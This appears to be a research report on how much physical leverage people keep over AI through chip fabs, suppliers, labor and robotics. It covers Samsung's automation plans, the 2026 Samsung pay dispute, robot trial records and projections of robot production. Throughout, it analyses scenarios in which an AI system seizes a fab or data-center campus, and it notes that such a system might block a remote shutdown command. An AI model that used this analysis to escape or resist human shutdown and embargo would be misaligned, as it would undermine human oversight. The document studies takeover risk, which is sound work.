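Samsung's goal of fully unmanned fabs by 2030 dates back to at least January 2024, when SemiMedia's *Samsung plans to achieve full automation in fabs by 2030* (2024) reported it. The project behind that news was much more modest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*, Samsung was developing a sensing system that could then automatically keep plasma, the charged gas used in etching, uniform across the wafer.

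Samsung promised less in its own announcement in February 2026. It plans to turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, with AI agents managing quality, production and logistics, and robots running lines, moving materials and assembling products (Samsung, 2026). Samsung did not promise to remove people, and the announcement does not mention chip fabs.

Samsung's plans for maintenance are more specific. In September 2026 it set up a group to develop fab robots, which will probably start with preventive maintenance, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*. In November the Korean newspaper ETNews published a timetable in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이, 2026). Under that timetable, a robotics team in the chip division, possibly the same group, will choose outside partners by the end of the year, evaluate their technology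 in 2027 and begin putting robots in fabs in 2028. That would leave Samsung at most two years to go from the first working robots to a fab without people, and the robots would have to handle parts supply and building maintenance as well as the machines.

Samsung also plans to show its first in-house manufacturing humanoid in January 2027, according to *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* (Kim, 2026). A trade-show demonstration will be weak evidence of how such a robot would perform in a cleanroom.

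Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, rivals and the three largest makers of memory chips, are reportedly developing common charging standards for mobile robots in chip plants (Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). Robots from different manufacturers could then use the same chargers (Uko (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). The project suggests that all three companies expect to run large mixed fleets, though the robots may still be unable to do repairs.

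No chipmaker seems to have published the share of its maintenance that robots complete without help. The most concrete result comes from packaging, where a Samsung executive said in 2023 that the company's first unmanned lines had cut manufacturing staff by 85 percent and equipment failures by 90 percent. Samsung had installed overhead carriers, lifts and conveyors, so much of the saving probably came from automating transport work, which front-end fabs had done years earlier. The supply-chain map that Cotra wants would include how physically automated TSMC is (Cotra and Lee). Without such figures for Samsung, outsiders cannot check its progress toward its 2030 goal.

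### The 2026 Samsung dispute

A pay dispute at Samsung tested how much a chipmaker depends on its workers. The company was earning record profits from the AI boom, and SK Hynix had paid its workers bonuses more than three times as large as Samsung's. Samsung's union demanded 15 percent of operating profit, according to Engadget's *Samsung union suspends strike after reaching tentative deal on bonuses*.

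On April 23, 2026, about 40,000 workers rallied at Samsung's Pyeongtaek complex, and many skipped the night shift that followed. The union said production fell by 58 percent in the company's foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design, and by 18 percent in memory. Samsung declined to comment (Jin (2026), in *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*).

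The drop in output ranged from 3.2 percent on one memory line to 74.3 percent on a foundry line, according to Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%*. A memory line makes huge quantities of a few standard products and runs largely automatically once it is stable. A foundry line may handle hundreds of different designs at once and needs skilled people at many more steps. AI hardware needs both kinds of chip, so the more labor-intensive foundry lines could limit overall production.

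The drop in finished chips was probably smaller than the drop the union reported. Daum's *Samsung strike could shake trust in chip supply chain, economist warns* notes that the union's figures track what it calls "moving", which appears to mean the flow of wafers through the fab. A fab can catch up on some wafers that arrive late. But the figures cover one shift, which is too short for neglected maintenance to cause trouble, so a long absence could do much more damage than they suggest.

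The union then called an 18-day strike for May 21, and about 48,000 members were expected to take part. *Samsung workers rally, call for larger share of AI profits* (Turki, 2026) reports a union estimate that a halt would cost more than 1 trillion won (about $670 million) a day. Outside analysts expected much less disruption, predicting that output at the affected plants would fall by only 3 to 4 percent for DRAM, the working memory in computers, and 2 to 3 percent for NAND, which stores data, according to All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung*. But production might have taken another two to three weeks to return to normal after the strike.

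A fab can't safely stop mid-production, because wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps. The day before the strike, Samsung was feeding fewer new wafers into some lines and arranging for essential staff to stay (Financial News (2026)). It had also gone to court, arguing that about 7,000 of the 78,000 employees in its chip division had to work as normal just to keep the lines safe and protect the wafers. The unions replied that weekend staffing would be enough (Kim (2026), in *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling*). On May 18 the court partly sided with Samsung. It ruled that this protective work had to continue at its usual level, barred two unions from disrupting it, and set a penalty of 100 million won (about $67,000) per day of violation. The unions read the wording as allowing weekend crews.

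Samsung's figure of 7,000 is a rare public estimate of the minimum staff a chipmaker needs for a short time. The company had a reason to make it high, since no one on the list would be able to strike. But those 7,000 would mainly have protected the plants and the wafers, and normal production would have needed more people. The figure also excludes workers at Samsung's suppliers.

The South Korean government averted the strike by mediating a deal on May 20, hours before the deadline (The Jakarta Post's *Samsung strike averted but bonuses of 416000 for some stoke concern* (2026)). Nearly 74 percent of the union members who voted approved the deal a week later. Chips make up about 35 percent of the country's exports, and the government could have used emergency powers to halt a walkout, according to ARY News' *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung Electronics*.

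With one night of disruption and a credible strike threat, the workers won a new bonus scheme. It pays 10.5 percent of operating profit for up to ten years, provided profits stay above certain levels. Reports differ on whether this is the profit of the whole company or only its chip division. An older bonus kept its cap of half a year's salary (Financial News (2026)). Sobhan (2026), in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, puts the new payment at about $370,000 per eligible worker in 2026, along with an average wage rise of 6.2 percent.

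### Did the dispute speed up automation?

Several commentators think the labor dispute drove Samsung's automation push. Saleem describes the company's data-sharing system as a way out of the union's grip, and 许, in *釜底抽薪！对工会妥协奖金之后，三星押注2030年实现AI无人工厂*, calls the dispute the push's direct catalyst. Neither cites confirmation from Samsung. Their case rests mostly on timing, since the data-sharing system became public in June and the robot group in September. But Samsung had the goal of unmanned fabs more than two years before the strike threat, and an engineering project with 60 partners probably took more than a month to prepare.

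Because the bonus in Samsung's deal is a share of profit, employing fewer people wouldn't reduce the total bonus payout. Each remaining worker would get more, unless the company renegotiated the formula. Automation would save ordinary wages, but its main benefit in the next dispute would be that a walkout stopped less of the plant. The dispute therefore plausibly strengthened an existing automation plan, though nobody has shown that Samsung spent more or changed its schedule because of it.

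Workers can also use their leverage to slow the automation that threatens it. The union at the carmaker Hyundai insists that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement", according to The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). But a union has to stay strong to enforce such a rule. Samsung's largest union reportedly lost its majority status within weeks of its victory, after membership fell sharply (Fan (2026), *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

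The dispute is only partly encouraging as a precedent for controlling AI. It shows that fab workers can organize quickly and that a company will pay a great deal to keep them at work. But the workers wanted a share of the AI boom, not an end to it, and both the government and the court tried to keep chips in production. A strike also doesn't affect processors already in data centers. Even if all of Samsung's fabs had stopped for 18 days, the company would have lost about 5 percent of a year's output, plus any losses during the restart.

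### Would the machines and manuals be enough?

Lee considers a much more drastic case than a strike, in which everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no manual contains, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. Unwritten skill of this kind, learned by doing a job, is called tacit knowledge.

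Experience at two fabs supports a milder version of his argument. After a winter storm led to a power cut at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the plant's experienced staff needed about six weeks to restore normal production. In 2023 TSMC postponed the opening of its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. By late 2024 the share of working chips in the fab's early production was about as high as at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC had transferred its expertise to another continent within a few years, largely by relocating staff.

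Cotra has two replies to Lee. Companies may train AI systems on this work while the experts are still doing it, because automating a Taiwanese engineer's job would be profitable. AI systems may also become so good at learning in general that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Training AI on expert work requires records of that work. Samsung's data-sharing system provides some by feeding fab data into an AI model meant to stabilize yields and detect defects. This data should help AI systems learn to diagnose faults and tune processes, but it is less useful for teaching repairs, because machine sensors do not record how a technician can tell by touch that a seal is seated properly.

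The time it takes to make a chip limits how fast anyone can learn by trial and error. If a wafer takes three months to finish and some mistakes appear only in the finished chip, an AI system would get about four complete rounds of feedback a year. It could try many settings at once and measure wafers partway through, so it might learn a lot from each round. But every failed experiment would use up chemicals and parts that a fab under embargo could not easily replace.

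Lee also questions how much companies would gain from automating the rest of the work. He suspects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks and doubts that a fab would run dramatically faster without people. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. This gives companies much more reason to put scarce expertise into software than to remove the last few technicians from a fab that already works.

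In a partial seizure, the experts would still be alive, and some might accept a job. Tacit knowledge would then be a barrier only if nearly everyone who had it refused to help. A seized fab might need a few dozen engineers to explain its machines to an AI system, and they would lose leverage as they explained more.

### The suppliers behind the fab

A fab with no staff would still need deliveries and service visits from other companies, above all ASML. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A laser in each machine hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to create the light, and the tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. ASML's service crews help keep the machines running, and one German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors.

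ASML may also be able to shut down its machines remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could do this to its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. A remote shutdown would work much faster than refusing to send a repair crew, although an AI system that controlled the fab's network might be able to block the command.

The US government has already tried withholding service crews. In October 2022 it restricted American support for advanced Chinese fabs, and the toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of storage chips. The company relied more on Chinese equipment, and by 2025 it was selling more advanced chips than before the restrictions. It had thousands of its own engineers and a government determined to help it. A seized fab without either would have a harder time, but one with a powerful state's protection might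 do just as well.

Chemicals are harder to stockpile than spare parts. Photoresist often keeps for only six months to a year, and its quality has to be extremely consistent. In 2019 one bad batch forced TSMC to scrap so many wafers that it lowered its revenue forecast for the quarter by about $550 million. Fabs can separate nitrogen from the air on site, but they buy most specialty gases from outside companies that purify them to very high standards.

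Large fabs kept running through two recent supply shocks. In 2019 Japan, whose companies made about 90 percent of the world's photoresist, tightened exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing by drawing on their stocks, buying from other sellers and using the shipments Japan still approved. In 2022 Russia's invasion shut down two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in many lithography lasers, and chipmakers again relied on reserves and other suppliers. An embargo on a seized fab would therefore have to include nearly every seller and last longer than the fab's stocks.

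Suppliers would lose money by joining an embargo. South Korea's chip industry association warned that the planned Samsung strike could harm companies that sell materials, parts and equipment, according to Financial News' *Samsung strike looms as semiconductor industry warns of spillover* (2026). A small chemical company that depends on one fab for most of its sales might not survive a long embargo unless a government compensated it.

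These suppliers may also be among the last to automate. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that companies have less incentive to train AI systems for the thousands of obscure components that chipmaking needs. A 40-person firm that makes one kind of valve could hardly afford robots designed for that job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem, because the same machine could work for the valve maker, the chemical plant and the mine.

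## Trials and working records of robots and driverless machines

By late 2026, robots were picking goods in warehouses, folding towels, loading parts at car plants and hauling ore, some of them for years with little help. Nearly all of this work was moving things from one place to another. People still supervised, rescued and repaired the machines. There seems to be no public record of a robot maintaining industrial equipment by itself, which is the work an AI system would most need if technicians stopped coming to work.

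About five million robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most repeat a programmed routine. An arm that welds the same joint thousands of times a week can't change a leaking pump seal. General-purpose robots depend on a newer kind of software that learns movements from examples.

### How a robot model works

A robot model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. In many of these recordings a person is steering the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. Training adjusts the model to maximize

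*the average of log p(recorded movements | recent images, instruction)*,

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the movements the robot really made. The model learns to move as the operator did in similar situations.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the startup Physical Intelligence that works this way. The model takes images from up to four cameras, including some from the past few seconds, and plans 50 small movements at a time, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements and then follows a new plan, so it can react if a shirt slips.

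The training data also includes videos of people and the robots' own practice attempts, many of them failures. A model that copied everything would learn the failures too, so each recording is labeled for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot works, the prompt specifies top quality and no mistakes. Adding lower-quality recordings made the model better at folding laundry when they were labeled, but could make it worse when they weren't. Companies can therefore train models on even the clumsy work of robots they have already deployed.

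The same model can sometimes combine skills to do a job it has not practiced. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team had recorded no demonstrations of this task. When it searched the training data, it found two of its own recordings of a robot handling an air fryer basket, plus some from a public collection. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the team then trained software to give those instructions instead. An AI system that understood a repair manual might coach a robot in the same way, if the robot could perform every step.

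### The best results of 2026

On tasks in its training data, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. On unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time. In one test, it folded shirts with two heavy industrial arms that had never appeared in its laundry recordings, and it succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten expert teleoperators, also trying the task on those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. The result shows that a skill can transfer to a new machine, but the teleoperators were working by remote control, and people folding shirts by hand would have done far better.

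Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, controls a humanoid robot's whole body, including its fingers. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid walking to a table, picking up a watering can and placing it in a bin on a low shelf. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the developer's success rates. The humanoid picked up objects from a shelf in 76 percent of attempts, from a table in 68 percent and from the floor in 46 percent. With a five-fingered hand, it succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36 percent of attempts to screw one in.

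Independent tests have produced worse results. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four publicly available models on one robot arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. None of the models could do this without extra training, so each first learned from 449 demonstrations totalling about 13 hours. The operator supervising the roughly 600 robot runs did not know which model was in control. The best models took about seven times as long per item as a person teleoperating the same arm. Arkhangelskiy also gives a human pace of about 2.7 seconds an item, presumably by hand, which would mean the best models took closer to thirty times as long.

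Stronger models than these existed in 2026. One of the two leaders, π0.5, was two versions older than π0.7, and Arkhangelskiy used each developer's default training recipe without tuning it. The test therefore shows what an ordinary buyer could get from free software, and the best companies were probably some way ahead.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested general-purpose models without extra training. It reports that no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on any task, and that success fell below 20 percent when something hid part of the object. Every model failed the tasks that required remembering an object no longer in view, because none could properly use earlier images. Newer designs such as π0.7 keep some of those images, so this weakness may not last.

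The models in that benchmark also tended to fail in the same ways, even though their designs differed. If one robot at an unattended site can't reach a valve behind a pipe, a second robot running similar software probably can't either. Spare robots would therefore protect the site against breakdowns, but not against jobs that are too hard for the robots.

Slow robots can partly make up for their speed by working longer. A robot that works 20 hours a day can be 2.5 times slower than a person on an eight-hour shift and still get as much done. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, puts most robots at 3 to 10 times slower than people, so one robot usually gets less done in a day than one worker.

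For a seized system, though, the robots' speed would hardly matter. A campus with 100,000 GPUs might need 50 hours of human work a day to replace failed processors. Robots seven times slower would need 350 hours a day, which 18 robots could supply. But they would have to be able to do the job without ruining expensive parts.

### What a video, a trial or a work record can prove

A company video shows that a robot did something at least once. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from the University of California, Berkeley, that appears to assemble a shelf, but a person did all the screwing and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip. Longer unedited videos are better evidence. The robot company Figure released an hour of uncut footage in which a humanoid sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent, at about a quarter of a worker's speed.

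Trials often give only an imprecise success rate. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers and found that most tested a robot only 10 to 20 times under each condition. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. Measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 380 attempts.

Small changes to the setup can also matter more than the choice of model. When Arkhangelskiy moved a camera and a bin to different sides of the robot, one model's completion rate changed by 22 points. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that these models are usually more sensitive to camera angle and starting position than to lighting or background. A robot that performs well in a laboratory may therefore need retraining in a machine room where the camera is at a slightly different height.

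Work records are stronger evidence because they cover months of use by customers who could stop paying. But they often leave out how much people helped. The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT has proposed measuring a fleet by

*active robots × hours of autonomous work × output compared with a person*.

By this measure, 1,000 robots that each work ten hours a day at a quarter of human output do 2,500 hours of human work a day. The hours worked are the difficult term. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, points out that the time a robot is switched on can include operator interventions, resets and pauses to cool down. AGIBOT's formula also doesn't subtract the hours that people spend helping and repairing the robots, which are the most important figure for judging physical leverage.

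### Robots in factories, laundries and warehouses

Humanoids have attracted the most attention, but few of them do paid work. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites an estimate from the research firm IDC that about 30 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into real-world work. The rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centers that collect training data. The longest public records, for humanoids and other robots, look like this:

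| Robot and place | Task | Record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit humanoid, GXO warehouse, Georgia | Moving plastic bins | More than 100,000 bins | Sellers |
| Digit humanoid, Schaeffler plants | Moving plastic bins | About 25,000 bins at roughly 98% accuracy | Sellers |
| Figure 02 humanoid, BMW, South Carolina | Loading sheet-metal parts | More than 90,000 parts in 11 months | Sellers |
| DYNA arms, commercial laundry | Folding towels | More than 200,000 towels in three months, 99% acceptable | Rivière and Denain |
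| Amazon Vulcan arm | Picking and storing varied goods | Close to human speed, asks for help with difficult items | Rivière and Denain |
| Boston Dynamics Stretch | Unloading heavy boxes | Faster than people, but a worker must bring it into position | Rivière and Denain |

Each of the humanoids in the table did one task in one controlled area. Figure has reported that its robots at BMW ran for about 1,250 hours, and its reported totals work out to 72 parts an hour. That is a respectable record for a new machine, but one full-time worker works more hours in a year.

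BMW has continued with newer robots and is expanding its tests in South Carolina and in Leipzig, Germany, according to eWeek's *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that a BMW logistics executive acknowledged in August that the robots in South Carolina are "still slower than humans". The same article quotes Ben Armstrong, who runs an industrial research center at MIT, on why simpler machines may be used for most factory jobs. He thinks a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem."

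Warehouse robots have gone further because companies can design the building around them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses is above 99 percent and may reach 99.9 percent. A robot that picks an item every ten seconds would fail between three and four times an hour at 99 percent reliability, and about once every three hours at 99.9 percent.

Amazon has installed more than a million robots. Most have limited autonomy, and the company still employs about 1.5 million people. Vulcan, its most versatile arm, works in a zone without people and can barely move from its position. When it can't handle an item, it calls a worker.

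In other cases, the person helping a robot may be far away. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a dry cleaner ran by itself 92 percent of the time. At that rate, it would need about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift, and one person could in theory look after 12 such robots if no two needed help at the same time. A company that uses Physical Intelligence's models says the newest version has reduced fatigue among its "remote intervention team."

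These helpers, like the engineers who diagnose a fab's faults remotely, would be easier for an AI system to replace than a worker who has to walk over and free a jammed box.

### Mines, roads and ports

Driverless machines have their longest records in mining. Komatsu's driverless trucks began hauling ore at a copper mine in northern Chile in 2008. Rivière and Denain write that Komatsu and Caterpillar have since deployed thousands of autonomous vehicles, which work around the clock with minimal oversight. Mines suit them because the company owns the roads, maps every route and can keep other traffic away. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto supervises its trucks from a control center in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers from the mines.

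People still do much of the other work at these mines, including operating most of the excavators that load the trucks, setting explosives, maintaining the roads, changing tires and repairing engines. Driving a truck was the most repetitive job and the easiest to separate from the rest. This supports Lee's view that someone has to be at the mine in Chile, though an automated mine needs fewer people on site than it once did.

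Driverless vehicles are harder to run on public roads. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025 with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. By that October its driverless trucks had covered more than 100,000 miles, roughly what one long-haul driver covers in a year, and the company aimed to have hundreds running by the end of 2026. The trucks drive between terminals, where people inspect, fuel and repair them.

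Driverless trucks face fewer obstacles on private roads. In the Permian Basin, Kodiak's trucks carry the sand used to fracture rock at oil and gas wells. This removes one group of workers from the supply chain for on-site gas power, although crews still drill the wells and run the pumps.

Ports show how slowly even a proven technology can spread. A terminal in Rotterdam has used driverless vehicles to carry containers since 1993, but many large ports still rely on human drivers. Some newer terminals in China have automated most of the movement between the ship and the storage yard. Even at automated terminals, people attach and release the bars that hold containers in place on a ship, and control-room operators take over cranes when something goes wrong.

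Dockworkers have slowed this change in the United States. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. They agreed to a 62 percent pay rise over six years but left the dispute over automation for later talks. The final contract, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated terminals and equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may add partly automated cranes if they protect union jobs.

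Unlike the bonus deal at Samsung, this contract directly requires that people keep working at a physical chokepoint. Ports handle much of the heavy equipment that data centers need, including transformers and generators, so dockworkers could help enforce an embargo on a seized campus. They could do little to stop chip shipments, because chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air. But the union wanted to protect jobs, and it could trade the ban for better pay in 2030.

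Automation worked at ports and mines long before most sites adopted it, whereas Cotra expects that companies would put capable AI to work within a couple of years. Operators had to rebuild terminals or map mines first, and ships and ore bodies last for decades. But these systems were expensive and specialized. A robot that could use existing tools and walk through existing doors would avoid much of that delay, so the skill of its hands matters a great deal.

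### The dispute over hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, doubts that today's methods will give robots skilled hands. In a September 2025 essay he argued that human dexterity depends on touch. He pointed to an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to light a match, despite seeing normally. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which detect pressure, vibration and the first signs of slipping. Most robot models learn from video and recorded movements, which contain almost none of this information, so he thinks more video will not help.

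Software that uses cameras well may compensate for simple hands and a lack of force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots have unlocked a door with a key without any sense of force, at about a fifth of human speed. The company's model has also folded shirts with simple two-fingered grippers. Generalist AI claims that its GEN-1 model succeeds more than 99 percent of the time on several simple tasks after about an hour of robot data for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99 percent reliability at human speed, even though the attached cables bend and sag.

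Engineers can also change the equipment instead of the robot's hand, by giving parts larger handles, replacing screws with clips and leaving room for a gripper. Warehouses, mines and ports already take this approach, and it explains most of their recorded success with robots and driverless machines.

Trials so far favor Brooks on humanlike hands and his critics on simpler tools. With the five-fingered hand, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 44 percent of attempts at tying a trash bag and 40 percent at sealing a plastic bag. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that a two-fingered gripper running the same model reached 89.6 percent on precise insertion. The tasks differ, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the two hands, but they do show that a robot can do some precise work without humanlike fingers. The light bulb results fit Brooks's argument better. A loose grip is enough to unscrew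 a bulb, but screwing one in requires keeping the threads aligned while turning, which people do largely by feel.

Amazon's Vulcan robot suggests both sides may be partly right. It is one of the few robots that handle a wide range of objects commercially, and Amazon fitted it with force sensors because cameras alone were not enough. If touch is what robots lack, companies can add sensors and start collecting touch data. Brooks's argument would then imply a delay of some years rather than a permanent limit.

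People's physical leverage over AI depends partly on where robots have to work. Existing fabs and data centers have cramped spaces, small fasteners and flexible cables. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside an ordinary desktop computer. One robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, but it took 27 seconds for each and had easy access to the ports. People therefore keep most of their leverage over existing sites. A company could give up much of that leverage by designing a new campus for robotic repair, and outsiders might take the design for an ordinary cost-saving measure.

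### Batteries, breakdowns and repair

Walking robots run out of power quickly. The best four-legged robots last about two hours on a charge, according to Rivière and Denain, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours. At a campus with its own power plant this is only an inconvenience, because robots can take turns charging and fixed arms can stay plugged in. Battery wear is a bigger problem. A robot that alternated two hours of work with an hour of charging would charge eight times a day. If its battery lasted 1,500 charges, the robot would need a new one about every six months.

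Interruptions are more frequent than breakdowns. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), an April presentation of early PhAIL results, reports an average of about four minutes between human assists. At that rate, a hundred robots would need help about 1,500 times an hour. If each assist took a minute, the site would still need about 25 people on duty at all times. The best commercial systems do much better. In one trial, DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention. But mistakes matter far less in folding napkins than in fitting coolant pipes, where a bad fit can flood a rack.

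Makers of humanoids rarely publish how long their machines run before a part fails. Figure has said the forearm was the part that failed most often on its robots at BMW, because it packs motors and wiring into a small space. O'Shei adds that motors can overheat during continuous work, a problem AGIBOT tries to solve by cooling the joints with liquid. After decades of refinement, conventional factory arms can run for tens of thousands of hours.

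Rivière and Denain report that a model from Skild AI can adapt when a robot's motor jams or a limb breaks off, so some damaged robots can remain useful. Google DeepMind makes a version of its model that runs entirely on the robot, so cutting a site's internet link would not necessarily stop the robots there.

The robots' makers and their customers' technicians currently do the repairs, so a fleet of robots creates a new group of people who can refuse to work. Their leverage depends on whether robots can also do the repairs. Suppose 100 robots each work 20 hours a day and break down once a week, which makes about 14 breakdowns a day across the fleet. If each repair took a technician four hours, the fleet would need about 57 hours of skilled work a day, or about seven full-time people.

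If the robots could do the same repairs at one seventh of human speed, 20 of them could keep the whole fleet running for as long as the spare parts lasted, much as Lee suggested. But repairing a robot means working with small screws, tight spaces and flexible cables, which are among the things robots still handle worst.

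## Production figures: how fast robots could multiply

Even if robots learned to repair power plants, computers and one another, factories would still have to build enough robots to replace the people who do that work now. Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and will probably make more than 50,000 in 2026. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that people run the factories. Robots that built other robots could eventually multiply much faster.

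### Output in 2025 and a naive projection

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend for two reasons. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so past sales are weak evidence of demand for robots that do useful work. The quadruped trend is more reliable because customers use quadrupeds for inspection and security. Chinese makers now sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, less than a tenth of what Boston Dynamics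 charges.

Projecting the humanoid trend to 2031 means six years of growth, or 12 doublings:

*16,000 × 2¹² = 65.5 million humanoids a year*.

Denain and Rivière give about 75 million, which appears to be a running total of all humanoids made. Their drone figure of 312 million also fits a running total, since drone output would reach about 73 million a year by 2031.

If humanoid output doubled exactly every six months, the running total would be about 87 million. Lengthening the doubling time by three days would lower it to about 77 million. If output doubled once a year instead, factories would make only about a million humanoids in 2031. The projection is therefore mainly useful for showing how much depends on the growth rate.

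### What wartime production suggests

To see how a rush of demand might change these trends, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier cases in which a war suddenly increased the need for complicated goods. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year, before and after the shock.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
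| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the highest figure, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones. Rubber production grew so fast because it started from almost nothing, and the industry still took four years to build, even with enormous government support. Ukraine's drone makers began in small workshops and reached more than 2 million drones a year, which shows that simple machines can at first be made without purpose-built factories. Humanoids have many more precise moving parts than drones, so tanks and planes are probably a better guide.

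For humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that growth slows before the shock, leaving output at about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months by the end of 2027. Output that doubles every nine months grows 2.52-fold in a year. Three years at the faster wartime pace would then give between

*200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million*

and

*200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million*

humanoids a year, close to their rounded range of 10 to 30 million.

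The comparison could be too cautious, since a machine that replaced a large share of manual labor would be worth far more than any product in the table. Falling prices would also attract buyers. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and notes that solar power became 20 percent cheaper each time production doubled. If robot costs fell at the same rate, a thousandfold increase in production would cut the cost to about $11,000.

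But wartime governments could order car plants to make tanks, and no government has done that for robots. Demand may also build up slowly. Lee gives the example of the robotaxi company Waymo, which has working driverless technology but still needs years to build vehicles and win approvals before most taxis are driverless (Cotra and Lee).

### Factories and gears

The first physical limit on robot production is the time it takes to build factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months if money were unlimited. Chinese factories more often take 10 to 12 months, and new ones in most Western countries take two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months.

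Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space needed to make robots on RoboFab, the plant where Agility Robotics makes its Digit humanoid. The 70,000-square-foot plant makes 150 to 500 robots a year, but Agility's target is 10,000. If it reached 60 percent of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for cars. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet.

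Denain and Rivière estimate that these factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Scaling up RoboFab's planned staff of 500 would give about 800,000, though larger plants should be more efficient. Until robots could do these jobs, the workers would be another group able to stop the expansion by refusing to work.

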